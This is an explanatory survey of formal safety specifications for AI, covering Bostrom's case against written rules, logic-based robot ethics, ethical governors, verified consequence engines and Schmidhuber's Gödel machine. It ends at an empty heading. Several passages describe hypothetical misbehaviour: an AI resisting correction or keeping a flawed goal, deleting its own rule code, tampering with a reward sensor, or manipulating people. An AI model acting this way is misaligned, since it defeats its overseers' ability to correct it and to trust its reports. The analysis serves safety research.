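# Formal safety specifications in provable AI safety and their descent from explicit rules

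## Bostrom's case against governing an AI by written rules

A formal safety specification states, in a language with exact mathematical meaning, what an artificial intelligence (AI) system may and may not cause. Engineers already write formal specifications for systems such as processors and railway signalling, and can then prove that a design meets them. Since about 2022, several research programmes, known collectively since 2024 as "guaranteed safe AI", have proposed doing the same for AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous.

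Formal safety specifications revive the old idea of making a machine safe by writing down the rules it must follow. The best-known case against that idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about how people might keep control of machines they build that are far more intelligent than humans. Bostrom argued that written rules would be incomplete and vague, and that people would probably get them wrong the first time. His examples were rules in English and goals in program code, so it is unclear how much of his argument applies to specifications that come with proofs.

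### Four ways to choose an AI's motives

Bostrom separates limiting what an AI can do from choosing what it will pursue. He calls the second task motivation selection and describes four methods for it. In direct specification, people write explicit rules or goals and program them in. Domesticity means giving the AI goals that confine it to a small range of activity, as with an "oracle" that only answers questions. Indirect normativity replaces a list of values with a procedure for working out what to value, such as asking what people would want if they had thought about it long and hard. Augmentation starts with a system that already has acceptable motives, such as a human brain, and raises its intelligence.

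The methods can be combined. *Superintelligence 14*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, observes that domesticity might make direct specification easier, because the AI would deal with a simpler world. Bostrom makes a similar point in a passage that the legal philosopher John Danaher quotes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (2014). He calls it extremely difficult to specify how a superintelligence should behave in the world in general, but thinks it might be feasible for one particular situation. This concession matters because nearly everything engineers have formally specified so far is a narrow system in a known setting.

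Direct specification gives the AI either a set of rules about conduct or a goal, which is a quantity to maximize.

### How a rule fails and how a goal fails

The standard example of such rules is the Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 short story by the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. Bostrom suspects that Asimov wrote the laws to fail in interesting ways and supply him with plots.

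In Danaher's own example of a failure, a robot that may not allow harm through inaction has to look constantly for harm to prevent, and people come to harm all the time. A superintelligent robot might decide that the safest course is to put all of humanity into comas.

Bostrom tries tightening the wording of the First Law by reading it as an instruction to minimise the probability that any human being comes to harm. The other two laws then never apply, because the First Law takes precedence and some available action will always have at least a tiny effect on that probability. The new wording also does not settle how to weigh a large risk to a few people against a small risk to many.

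A goal avoids some of this. In the usual formal treatment the programmer supplies a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible world w, and the AI picks the action a for which the expected utility is largest: the sum, over all worlds, of P(w | a) × U(w), where P(w | a) is the probability of world w given the action. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), counts it as an advantage that such a function can express the preferences behind a set of rules and also settle what to do when the rules conflict. (Hibbard still doubts that people can state their values adequately as rules of any kind, and would have the machine learn them statistically.)

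The difficulty then lies in defining U. Bostrom gives the example of a programmer who wants U to measure happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term. Defining it in other human words, such as enjoyment or flourishing, only postpones the problem, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.

Suppose the programmer does produce a definition in terms of pleasure. Bostrom describes an AI that fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged to produce the most pleasurable experience for the resources used. To save resources, the AI simulates only a mind's reward circuitry and omits memory, perception and language. If its definition of pleasure permits, it also replaces repeated computations with a lookup table. Each of these steps increases total pleasure under that definition, so a maximiser has reason to take them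 all, and the result contains nothing a person would recognise as a happy life.

Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm made a more general argument of this type in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), two years before Bostrom's book. They imagine a genie that will return in fifty years, demand a consistent set of moral principles, and then enforce those principles throughout the universe for ever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some stories does exactly as told. The genie is dangerous because it has enormous power and recognises only precise specifications, which it applies without common sense.

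Muehlhauser and Helm then consider what the machine would do under several moral theories. If it were told to minimise human suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If it were told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground, because that could be easier than satisfying the desires they already have. They argue that rules work no better. Two rules can conflict, and a single rule can be impossible to keep, as when every available action, including doing nothing, harms someone. If the rules are separate from the machine's goals, they obstruct those goals, and a capable machine could delete the code that contains them or build a second machine without it. If the rules are part of its goals, the machine needs a definition of "harm", which raises the same problem as defining pleasure.

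This argument is easy to overstate. Danaher, who builds on Muehlhauser and Helm's paper, writes that every known moral rule has defeating counterexamples, and gives the familiar one of killing a patient to supply organs to five others. Muehlhauser and Helm say they cannot show this for every moral theory. They list more than a dozen that they have not examined and invite readers to try those theories on the genie. *Superintelligence 14* goes further, arguing that paperclip stories and Asimov's plots show only that a few people who spent a little time on the problem did not find a watertight specification. A thousand researchers might find one in a decade. The usual reply is that value is "fragile", so that a small error could make a specification useless, as one wrong digit does a phone number, but the same notes acknowledge that how far this holds for values is controversial.

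### The comparison with law

On page 139 of his book, Bostrom compares a rule set for a superintelligence operating in the world at large to a legal system, which is perhaps its closest existing analog. He argues that law works because of several aids that the AI's rule set would lack.

Legal systems developed through long trial and error, and much of any statute book corrects earlier statutes. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent machines, so anyone writing rules for them would be guessing which cases will arise.

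Law also has the advantage of regulating human societies, which change slowly compared with the changes a superintelligence might cause. Muehlhauser and Helm similarly argue that a machine that learns ethics from examples will, if superintelligent, produce circumstances unlike any in those examples.

A legislature can revise a law that turns out badly. Bostrom's argument assumes that developers cannot do the same with an AI's rules, because the AI is strong enough to prevent correction and has a goal that correction would frustrate. If developers can still switch off and retrain the system, that assumption fails, and they can improve the rules by trial and error, much as legislatures improve statutes.

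Bostrom gives most weight to the people who apply the law. Judges and juries use some common sense and decency when they interpret a text, and they disregard readings that are logically possible but obviously not what the lawgivers meant. A court judging Danaher's robot would quickly reject the reading that a coma is a form of protection. The argument assumes that a machine would lack this kind of judgment, or at least that such judgment would not control what it did.

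Bostrom concludes that it is "probably" beyond human ability to write a highly complex set of detailed rules that applies across very diverse circumstances and get it right on the first implementation. This is an argument from analogy, and it is strongest for the case he has in mind, a single very powerful agent that acts everywhere. If the agent is less powerful or acts more narrowly, at least one of the premises weakens.

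Bostrom also quotes Bertrand Russell, who had spent years on the foundations of mathematics, as saying that everything is vague "to a degree you do not realize" until you try to make it precise. He lists questions one would have to settle about Asimov's First Law: whether a sadist is harmed when someone stops him from tormenting his victim, how physical pain compares with social injustice or ugly architecture, what a human being is, and why animals and digital minds do not count.

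### Four weaknesses

Bostrom does not number his objections. Sorted by what goes wrong, they come to four, and the numbers here are an editorial convenience.

1. Written rules do not cover every situation. Their authors can list only the cases they think of, and a powerful AI will meet or create others.
2. Their words are vague. "Harm" and "human being" seem clear until someone has to decide a borderline case, or to write the definition in code.
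3. A literal and capable agent follows the letter of the rule against its intent. Bostrom's term is "perverse instantiation": as EA Forum's *Perverse instantiation* defines it, the AI achieves the goals it was given, but in a way its programmers did not intend.
4. They must be right at the first attempt. If the AI can resist correction, a small error is permanent, and its consequences grow with the AI's power.

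These problems are separate, and fixing one can leave another unchanged or make it worse. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a programmer who defines pleasure using a proposal from neuroscience, that a sensation becomes pleasant when certain "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add a "pleasure gloss" to it. This definition would reduce the second weakness, since it is far less vague than the everyday word. The third would remain just as serious, because a machine that maximised pleasure in this sense could restructure human brains so that lying motionless on the ground carries the greatest possible gloss.

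Unlike the rest, the fourth concerns the situation more than the text. A vague rule is vague no matter who follows it, but whether a rule has to be right the first time depends on how much damage the agent can do before someone notices and whether anyone can then stop it.

### Davis's reply

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought that Bostrom had misjudged where the difficulty lies. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, Davis (2014) compares the passage about memory registers to arguments from the 1960s that no machine could be intelligent because machines only manipulate registers. Bostrom assumes that AI will overcome that obstacle for intelligence in general, including computer vision, and Davis questions why it should remain for ethics. He considers an understanding of ordinary human morality "one of the easier problems facing AI", and one that a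 superintelligence would have to solve anyway. To manipulate people skilfully, as Bostrom fears, an AI must know what they consider moral. Davis finds it hard to see what would be technically difficult about getting an AI with that knowledge to comply.

Davis proposes his own rule. He would choose admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI cannot manipulate their preferences, let it read their biographies, and then instruct it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." He intends this as a minimum standard that would keep the AI from exterminating or enslaving anyone, not as a guide to everyday decisions.

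The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit that had published Muehlhauser and Helm's paper, replied in 2015 with *Davis on AI capability and motivation*. The reply distinguishes understanding a morality from having it, since a person can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. It also gives a reason to expect AI to progress more slowly in ethics than in vision. Developers can easily see whether a program is getting better at visual puzzles, but people disagree about the right answers to moral questions, and a moral failure need not make the system less powerful. Programmers would also still have to get Davis's instruction about admirable dead people into the machine. If they did so before the AI was intelligent, they would have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" in code themselves, while waiting to use the AI's own grasp of those words would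 require another safeguard in the meantime.

Davis has turned out to be largely right that an AI can understand what people mean. Present-day language models can easily explain why a coma is not what anyone means by safety from harm. This greatly weakens the version of the third weakness in which the machine is too literal-minded to see the intent, but not the version in which it sees the intent and pursues something else. MIRI has the stronger argument on that second version, because Davis's review contains no method for connecting what an AI understands with what it does. Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* attacks the same scenarios on different grounds, calling them logically incoherent. MIRI regards his argument and Davis's as similar and gives both the same reply.

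Davis's rule is also closer to indirect normativity than to direct specification in Bostrom's classification. The instruction is one sentence long, and the phrase "mostly seriously disapproved" is very vague. Almost all of its content comes from the biographies and from the machine's estimate of what their subjects would have thought about things they never saw. So even if the proposal works, it does not support writing the rules out.

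For anyone who does want to write out the rules, the more useful part of the review is the modest aim of excluding only a few catastrophes. Bostrom's hardest questions arise when the rules must rank every possible state of the world. A standard with the narrower aim doesn't have to settle how much ugly architecture matters.

### From a written rule to a formal specification

Davis would leave interpretation to the machine, whereas a formal specification is meant to leave nothing to interpret. Muehlhauser and Helm were pessimistic about rules but had some sympathy with this aim. One lesson they draw is that the design of an AI's goals "must be explicit to be safe".

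Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers. In English the requirement might be "return a list in order". To make it formal, the programmer needs a formal language, which consists of a fixed stock of symbols, rules of grammar that determine which strings of symbols are sentences, and definitions that determine exactly when each sentence is true. Call the items of the output b₁, b₂, …, bₙ. The requirement becomes:

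for every i from 1 to n − 1, bᵢ ≤ bᵢ₊₁.

This is a formal specification, a statement of required behaviour with an exact mathematical meaning, so two people cannot disagree about whether a given output satisfies it.

Now consider a program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list. An empty list has no neighbouring items, so no pair of neighbours is out of order, and the specification holds. The program is correct by the letter and useless. The obvious patches help less than one might expect. Here is what a perverse program could still return for the input 3, 1, 3:

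| Requirement on the output | An output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, and as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, as long as the input, and containing every number that occurs in the input | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, and containing each number exactly as often as the input does | 1, 3, 3 only |

The missing clause, in the last row, requires the output to contain exactly the input's items, repetitions included. With that clause, the specification is complete in the strong sense that each input list has exactly one output that satisfies it.

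The next step is to prove that a particular program meets the specification. A proof starts from axioms, statements that everyone concerned accepts without proof. One axiom about numbers is that for any x and y, either x ≤ y or y ≤ x. Another axiom, the principle of induction for lists, is that if a statement holds for the empty list, and continues to hold whenever an item is added to a list, then it holds for all lists. Rules of inference determine which sentences follow from which. The axioms and rules make up a formal theory, and a proof in that theory is a finite series of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules.

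Take a program that sorts by insertion. It returns the empty list unchanged. Given a longer list, it sets the first item x aside, sorts the rest, and puts x back directly before the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if no item is. The proof that this works goes by induction:

- For the empty list both clauses hold, since there is nothing to be out of order and nothing to lose.
- Assume that the program sorts the shorter list correctly. Putting x back adds one copy of x and removes nothing, so the items are again exactly those of the input.
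- The order can go wrong only next to x. The item after x, if there is one, is at least as large as x, because that is how the program chose the place. For the item before x, call it p, the program found that x ≤ p is false, so by the axiom p ≤ x.
- Both clauses therefore hold for the longer list, and by induction for every list.

A fully formal version would break each of these steps into many small lines, which would be tedious for a person to read but easy for a machine to check. A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line is an axiom or follows by a rule. It can be short and simple because it does not have to find the proof and needs no information about the purpose of sorting. The result covers infinitely many input lists, which testing cannot do.

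The same checker would also accept a proof that the empty-list program meets the one-clause specification. That proof is shorter and valid. The error is in the specification, which omits the programmer's wish to get the items back, so the checker cannot detect it. Formal language has removed the second weakness, the vagueness of "in order", but not the third. A program that meets only the minimum requirements of the text is enough to expose the gap, even without a clever or hostile agent.

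Even the complete specification constrains only the output list. A program that sorts perfectly and then erases the disk satisfies both clauses. This is seldom a worry with sorting, because people know what a sorted list looks like and can run the program, see the mistake and add a clause. Nobody has a clause for "harm" as short and final as the one about keeping the items, though computer scientists had begun trying to state Asimov's First Law in logic twenty years before Bostrom's book.

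## Early attempts to write robot ethics in logic

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, discuss "softbots", programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer. They imagine a user who tells a softbot to bring disk use below 90 per cent. The softbot does so by deleting documents that exist nowhere else, which follows the order exactly because the order did not mention documents. Weld and Etzioni wanted a way to prevent such accidents that a program of the time could compute in practice.

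### Harm as a change to a listed fact

Their softbot uses a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading from the present state of the world to a goal. The planner represents the world as a list of facts, and each action's description lists every fact the action changes. Harm is then a change to a fact that someone has marked for protection.

The stronger of their two constraints is called dont-disturb. Write W₀ for the state of the world when the user gives the order, and Wⱼ for its state after the plan's j-th action. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, at every step j and for every object to which the condition C could apply,

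if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

To protect documents, the user could choose as C "f is on the backup tape, or f is a file on the disk", for any f. Suppose the planner needs disk space and could get it by deleting a document named paper.tex. Before adding an action to a plan, it checks the action's effects against each constraint. Deleting paper.tex would make the second half of C false, and the first half is already false because nobody has backed the document up. So the planner must either find space elsewhere or add a step that copies the document to tape before deleting it. If no safe plan exists, the softbot should refuse the user's order.

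The weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only to the end of the plan. If C was true at the start, it must be true at the end, unless the user's goal requires C to be false. A softbot that has to print a compressed file may therefore uncompress it, as long as it compresses the file again afterwards.

Because dont-disturb compares each state with W₀, the softbot only has to avoid adding violations, not repair existing ones. Such constraints can never conflict, since a softbot that does nothing satisfies them all. This answers Muehlhauser and Helm's objection that some rules are impossible to keep, but only because the softbot has no duty to prevent harm. When Weld and Etzioni consider adding that duty, they predict that the agent might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to avert, which is also the problem with Danaher's robot.

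A planner that makes these checks returns only plans that satisfy every dont-disturb constraint, provided that the softbot has all the relevant facts, nothing else changes the world, and every action has exactly its listed effects. The guarantee does not cover restore constraints, because the planner may commit to an action whose effects no later action can undo, even when a less disruptive action was available.

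Weld and Etzioni chose these checks because they require little computation. They had considered giving the agent a utility function, but the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They had also considered making the agent prove, in a general logic of time, that each action was harmless before taking it, but they thought this approach was computationally intractable, though elegant.

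The constraints deal best with vagueness, the second of Bostrom's four weaknesses, because they replace "harm" with conditions that are either true or false in the planner's model. The first weakness, incomplete coverage, remains because the softbot protects only what someone has listed. The third also remains. A plan that emptied paper.tex but left the file in place would free space and satisfy the constraint, which concerns only whether the file exists. Weld and Etzioni's planner stops at any plan that works, so it is less likely to find such loopholes than a maximiser would be, but nothing in its design steers it away from them. The fourth weakness hardly arises, since a user who loses a document this way can add a constraint and the softbot will not resist.

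### A proof of permission for every action

Twelve years later, *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed an approach much closer to the one Weld and Etzioni had set aside. A robot would perform an action only if there was a proof that the action was permissible. People would choose the ethical code, whether utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture, and translate it into a deontic logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for obligation and permission. They would add general truths about time and events, and particular facts such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works. If the logic did not settle whether an action was permissible, the robot would stop and wait for humans to decide.

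The simplest deontic logic has an operator that means "it ought to be the case that P". It doesn't represent agents, so it can't express whose duty P is. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic developed by the philosopher John Horty, which can express both "robot R ought to see to it that P" and "robot R sees to it that P".

Bringsjord and colleagues use the example of an intensive care unit with two robots. R1 looks after a patient on life support, and R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs an expensive drug. R1 could end its patient's life support so that five other people receive organs, and R2 could delay the drug to save money. They stipulate that the best outcome is for neither robot to take these actions, then check whether that outcome follows from each of four candidate codes.

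| Code | What the robots ought to do | Does the best outcome follow? |
|---|---|---|
| J | R1 ends life support | No |
| J* | R1 ends life support, and R2 delays the drug | No |
| O | R2 does not delay the drug | No |
| O* | R2 does not delay the drug, and R1 does not end life support | Yes |

The proof for O* is short. By definition, O* includes O, so R2 ought to see to it that the drug is not delayed. O* also states that R1 ought to see to it that life support continues. The proof then assumes that the robots do what they ought to do, so life support continues and the drug arrives on time, which is the best outcome. Strictly, this assumption covers only "stringent" obligations, those that a robot is obliged to be under, and the authors leave it to people working with the prover to show that the code's obligations are stringent.

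This result holds only under certain conditions, one of which is that the robots comply. People also ranked the outcomes by hand, so the logic did not determine that a dead patient is worse than an unpaid bill. The row for code O is more encouraging. The attempted proof fails because O, though it contains nothing objectionable, has no rule for R1. A formal method can therefore expose a gap in a code, which helps with the first weakness, provided that someone has separately written down the outcome they want.

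Bringsjord and colleagues did not formalise Asimov's laws, which need a more expressive logic than the one in their example. They do sketch the First Law: for every robot x, human y and state of affairs p, if p is injurious to y, then x ought to see to it that p does not occur. The grammar of this sentence is exact, but "injurious" is an undefined symbol. Bostrom's questions about the sadist and the ugly building return as soon as anyone tries to define it. (Later attempts to define harm formally start from causal models.)

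They also acknowledge a more technical problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm had found in 1963. Suppose that:

1. Jones, a surgeon, ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
2. It ought to be that if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. He does not perform it.

The scenario is plausible, but in the simplest deontic logic the first two statements imply that Jones ought to tell the patient, the last two imply that he ought not to, and an axiom rules out having both obligations. Classical logic allows a proof of anything from a contradiction, so once a human neglected a duty, a robot that needed a proof of permission before acting would have one for every action. Bringsjord and colleagues were trying to adapt and mechanise other deontic logics, which avoid the paradox. They also recommended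 against deploying robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English. Bostrom would presumably have counted a superintelligence acting in the world at large as such a situation.

### Governors, and proofs about governors

The roboticist Ronald Arkin put the rules in a separate component, an "ethical governor" that sits between an armed robot's control program and its weapons. It holds two lists of logical formulas: prohibitions, drawn mainly from the laws of war, and obligations, from the mission's orders. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and some obligation requires it to. In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a zone where its orders allow attacks. The governor blocks the strike because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property.

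When the orders do not cover a case, the governor holds fire by default. This is a sensible response to incomplete rules, but it does not help when the missing rule is a prohibition. The governor applies its rules as each case arises, and nobody proved in advance that its program applies them correctly. The design also assumes that the drone's sensors can tell soldiers from civilians.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, examined whether such a component does what its designers intended. Their "consequence engine" simulates each available action, scores the predicted outcomes and keeps only the least harmful actions, putting human safety before the robot's. They used model checking to verify it, in which a program tests whether a logical formula holds in every possible execution of a system. Engineers still value their checker because it runs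 on the agent's actual code. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) adds that the checking takes place beforehand, so it does not slow the robot down.

The test world was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. At each step, each of two simulated humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole, and the robot could block their path. The team could not verify that nobody ever falls in, because sometimes the hole lies between the robot and the person. They did verify that whenever the robot registers that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall in. They then removed the grid and fed the engine every combination of four predicted outcomes for four abstract actions. The engine selected an action that it predicted would drop a human into the hole only when it predicted the same of every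 other action.

That second result is about the simulator's predictions, and the proof would hold even if all of them were wrong. In a related study, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) make this restriction explicit. They verified that an agent picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs", where its beliefs are the facts stored in its program. People write the agent's ethical policy, which consists of a list of principles and a ranking of how bad it is to violate each one.

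*Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that failed to evacuate people during a fire at night. Its rule was the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences, which *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) had also put into logic. One of the doctrine's conditions is that a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because electricity costs money. People can't leave a dark house, so the lights were a means to their escape. Because the lights also had a negative value, the rule forbade switching them on.

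The designers missed a consequence of their own rule in a short and apparently straightforward model, without any clever agent looking for a loophole. This is a very plain example of the third weakness. They could correct it because the house was a program on their computer, although the researchers who created the original system could not agree on how. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that it is no longer a means to the escape.

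Their more general remedy is to verify both that the program applies its ethical theory correctly and that it does the obviously right thing in particular scenarios, such as always evacuating when there is a fire. This is good practice, and it would catch the smart home's error, but only if someone had thought to include the fire scenario.

### From symbols to the world

All of these systems reason about symbols that people have connected to the world by hand. *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, from the rescue robotics centre CRASAR, describes a researcher who told the press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was in fact avoiding sources of heat. Someone could have proved that robot's program correct with respect to the symbol "human" without making it any safer around a person whose thick coat hid their body heat.

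The consequence engine gives a rough idea of how much a model can differ from what it models. An earlier version of the experiment used small physical robots, some of them playing the humans. When two "humans" were in danger, the robot saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent, so it saved neither in roughly four runs out of ten. On the grid, the first human never falls in. Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the crudeness of the grid, which lets the robot reach any square in a single step.

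They could also calculate that the second human falls in with probability 0.71875, by exporting their program to a checker that handles probabilities. A probabilistic model of consequences therefore existed by 2015, for a world of 25 squares and a coin toss that the designers had stipulated, but the engine did not use those probabilities to choose actions. Weld and Etzioni's planner assumed that every action has fully predictable effects, and in the hospital example each pair of actions leads to one fixed outcome. Arkin's governor used estimates of how likely each weapon was to destroy its target, but these were hypothetical figures entered by hand. None of these systems had a model of its real surroundings from which it could calculate how likely an action was to cause harm, so none could offer a guarantee about that probability.

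## The Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after a proof

In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can change itself only after proving a statement about the change. This was three years before Bringsjord and colleagues proposed a robot that needs proof that each of its actions is permitted. Schmidhuber named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal theory can contain sentences about itself. The machine's theory also covers probabilities, so its proofs can be about expected results in uncertain surroundings, which the robots' logics could not express. Schmidhuber wanted to build an optimally efficient problem solver and was not trying to make it safe.

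### The parts of the machine

The machine is a computer that runs for a lifetime of T steps. Its program, p, has two parts that share the computer's time. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for improvements to p, which can include improvements to itself because it is part of p.

A utility function u defines improvement. Schmidhuber's standard example is

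u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ],

where s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of its surroundings, and r is the reward that arrives as an input at each step. The function is therefore the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

Before the machine starts, people write a set of axioms and store them in p. They describe:

- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the machine's state from one step to the next;
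- costs and rewards, for example that total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1;
- the environment, about which the axioms may assume very little (it follows some computable probability distribution) or a great deal (it is completely predictable);
- the starting state, including the text of p;
- the utility function;
- ordinary mathematics, including probability theory.

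It may seem circular for p to contain a full description of p, but a program can include instructions for printing itself.

The proof searcher runs many small programs, which Schmidhuber calls proof techniques, that build proofs line by line. A technique can add a line only by fetching an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the current contents of some part of the machine's memory. Invalid lines therefore cannot get into a proof, so nobody has to check the proof afterwards.

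The searcher gives each technique w a probability P(w), and shorter techniques get higher probabilities. In round i it runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for 2ⁱ × P(w) steps each. If a technique w would produce the needed proof in f steps, the whole search takes at most a constant multiple of f steps, and the constant is proportional to 1/P(w). Schmidhuber correctly calls this an optimal order of complexity, but that measure ignores the size of the constant. For a technique of 20 instructions, each chosen from 10 options, 1/P(w) is 10²⁰. He hopes that the machine will find a rewrite that reduces such delays, but it has to find the first such rewrite with the slow searcher.

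### The target theorem and the switch

A proposed rewrite is a program called switchprog. A single bit, switchbit, determines whether the machine runs it. Before that can happen, the searcher must produce a proof whose last line has this form, for some time t₁ in the near future:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)].

The symbol ⊕ means "with this bit set to that value". The formula says that expected utility is higher if the machine runs switchprog at t₁ than if it continues with p, which would keep searching for other rewrites.

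Once the searcher has such a proof, a short routine tests whether there is still time before t₁. If there is, the routine sets switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed and hands control to switchprog. Only this routine can set the bit or start switchprog. Once running, switchprog may overwrite any part of p, including the axioms and the proof searcher.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem says that the Gödel machine does not settle for a small gain and miss a larger one, even though it accepts the first improvement it can prove. The right-hand side of the target theorem is the value of continuing with p, which already includes the value of every rewrite that p might find later. If waiting for a better rewrite were worth more than switching now, the inequality would be false, and a consistent theory of the right kind would not prove it. By the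 same reasoning, a rewrite that led to destructive changes later would have a low expected utility, and the proof would fail.

"Globally optimal" here means only that switching now is better than continuing to search, given the axioms and the initial searcher, so a better program than switchprog may still exist.

The theorem assumes that people can write u formally and that the axioms are consistent. For Schmidhuber's purpose, the axioms must also be true of the machine and its surroundings, because consistent axioms can still be false. For example, an axiom that a certain input never occurs may be consistent with the rest of the theory, but a proof that relies on it can approve a rewrite that fails when that input arrives. The searcher must also reason about the value of its own future proofs. Löb's theorem makes this difficult because it limits what a formal theory can prove about its own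 reliability.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever change. The machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove useful. Gödel showed that any consistent theory that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and a machine with limited time will also miss many proofs that exist. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "then humans cannot do much either." This is unconvincing as a description of engineering, since programmers improve software every day by trying a change and seeing whether it helps.

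### One small rewrite

Suppose the solver earns a reward of 1 for each list it sorts. It sorts by insertion, at 1,000 steps per list, and the searcher has come across a method that needs only 500. Installing the new method takes 10,000 steps, during which the machine does nothing else, and it has 10¹² steps left to live. (The numbers are invented, and they leave out the time that the search itself takes.)

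The proof first has to show that the new method meets the complete specification of sorting. Then come the costs:

| Choice | Lists sorted in the remaining lifetime |
|---|---|
| Keep the old method for good | 1,000,000,000 |
| Install the new method now | 1,999,999,980 |

The second row is 20 lists short because installation uses up steps. With only 20,000 steps left, both choices would yield 20 lists, and with fewer the machine should keep its current code.

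However, the target theorem compares switching now with continuing to search, not with keeping the old method for good. Suppose that d more steps of search would turn up a third method, which needs only 250 steps per list and also takes 10,000 steps to install. Installing the second method in the meantime lets the machine sort d/1,000 extra lists during the search, but the installation takes 10,000 steps, in which the third method could have sorted 40 lists. Waiting is therefore better if d is below 40,000. The proof has to rule out such an early discovery or show that it is too unlikely to matter.

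In a similar example from Schmidhuber, the machine doubles the speed of a subroutine of its proof searcher. He argues that proving this rewrite worthwhile may be easy, because the rewriting time is negligible compared with the machine's lifetime and the proof only has to establish which side of the inequality is larger, without calculating either. That seems right for the figures in the table, but a proof about what the search will find next could be much harder.

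### A proof about a written goal

The Gödel machine resembles later proposals for provable safety in requiring a proof before any change to its software takes effect. The proof must show, from an explicit description of the machine's surroundings, that the change meets an explicit standard. The machine therefore has to establish in advance what a rewrite will lead to, whereas Arkin's governor applied its rules to each case as it came up.

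The Gödel machine has large gaps as a safety measure. Only changes to its code need a proof, so the initial solver can act on the world without proving anything. The proof shows that a rewrite is better on average but doesn't show that its effects are acceptable, so the machine can adopt a rewrite with a small chance of disaster if its utility function gives that chance little weight. The machine can also remove the proof requirement. Schmidhuber mentions environments where it gets the most reward by repeating one action, such as activating a pleasure centre, as fast as possible, and there it may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

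The machine protects its goal. Schmidhuber considers whether it could switch to a "bogus" utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing, and concludes that it could not, because it would first have to prove the switch useful according to its present function. This protection is valuable if the present function is right, but it also preserves a wrong one, and the axioms could not reveal the mistake because the utility function is one of them.

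In the axiom that adds 3 to the total reward whenever two input bits are both 1, the bits were presumably meant to show that something good had happened. But a rewrite that makes the machine tamper with the sensor, so that the bits are always 1, increases u, and a proof of this would be valid. This is the third of Bostrom's four weaknesses, obedience to the letter against the intent, and the proof requirement does not prevent it here. The design worsens the fourth, the need to get the text right the first time, because it gives the machine a reason to keep its first utility function.

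### Attempts to build one

Schmidhuber worked on an implementation with Bas Steunebrink, a colleague at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA. They presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) at a conference on artificial general intelligence. The machine was still unfinished two years later, when Steunebrink said in an interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that he was collaborating on it with MIRI.

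By then Steunebrink had built Sleight, a programming system in which running code can inspect and modify itself. Sleight divides the computer's work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two of them, which gave a program on an average desktop about 50 million chances per second to examine its own state. Steunebrink considered that part of the problem solved. He was still encoding an exact description of how the system runs in a form the system could reason about, and he did not know how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that includes the prover. He also named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

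By 2016 he was working on a different approach, in which a system makes small, reversible changes to itself without first proving anything, and keeps those that experience supports. His explanation in *How Can AI Learn to Be Safe?* (Davey, 2016) begins, "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity". This problem lies more in the environment axioms than in the logic, so a faster theorem prover would not remove it.

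### The Darwin Gödel Machine

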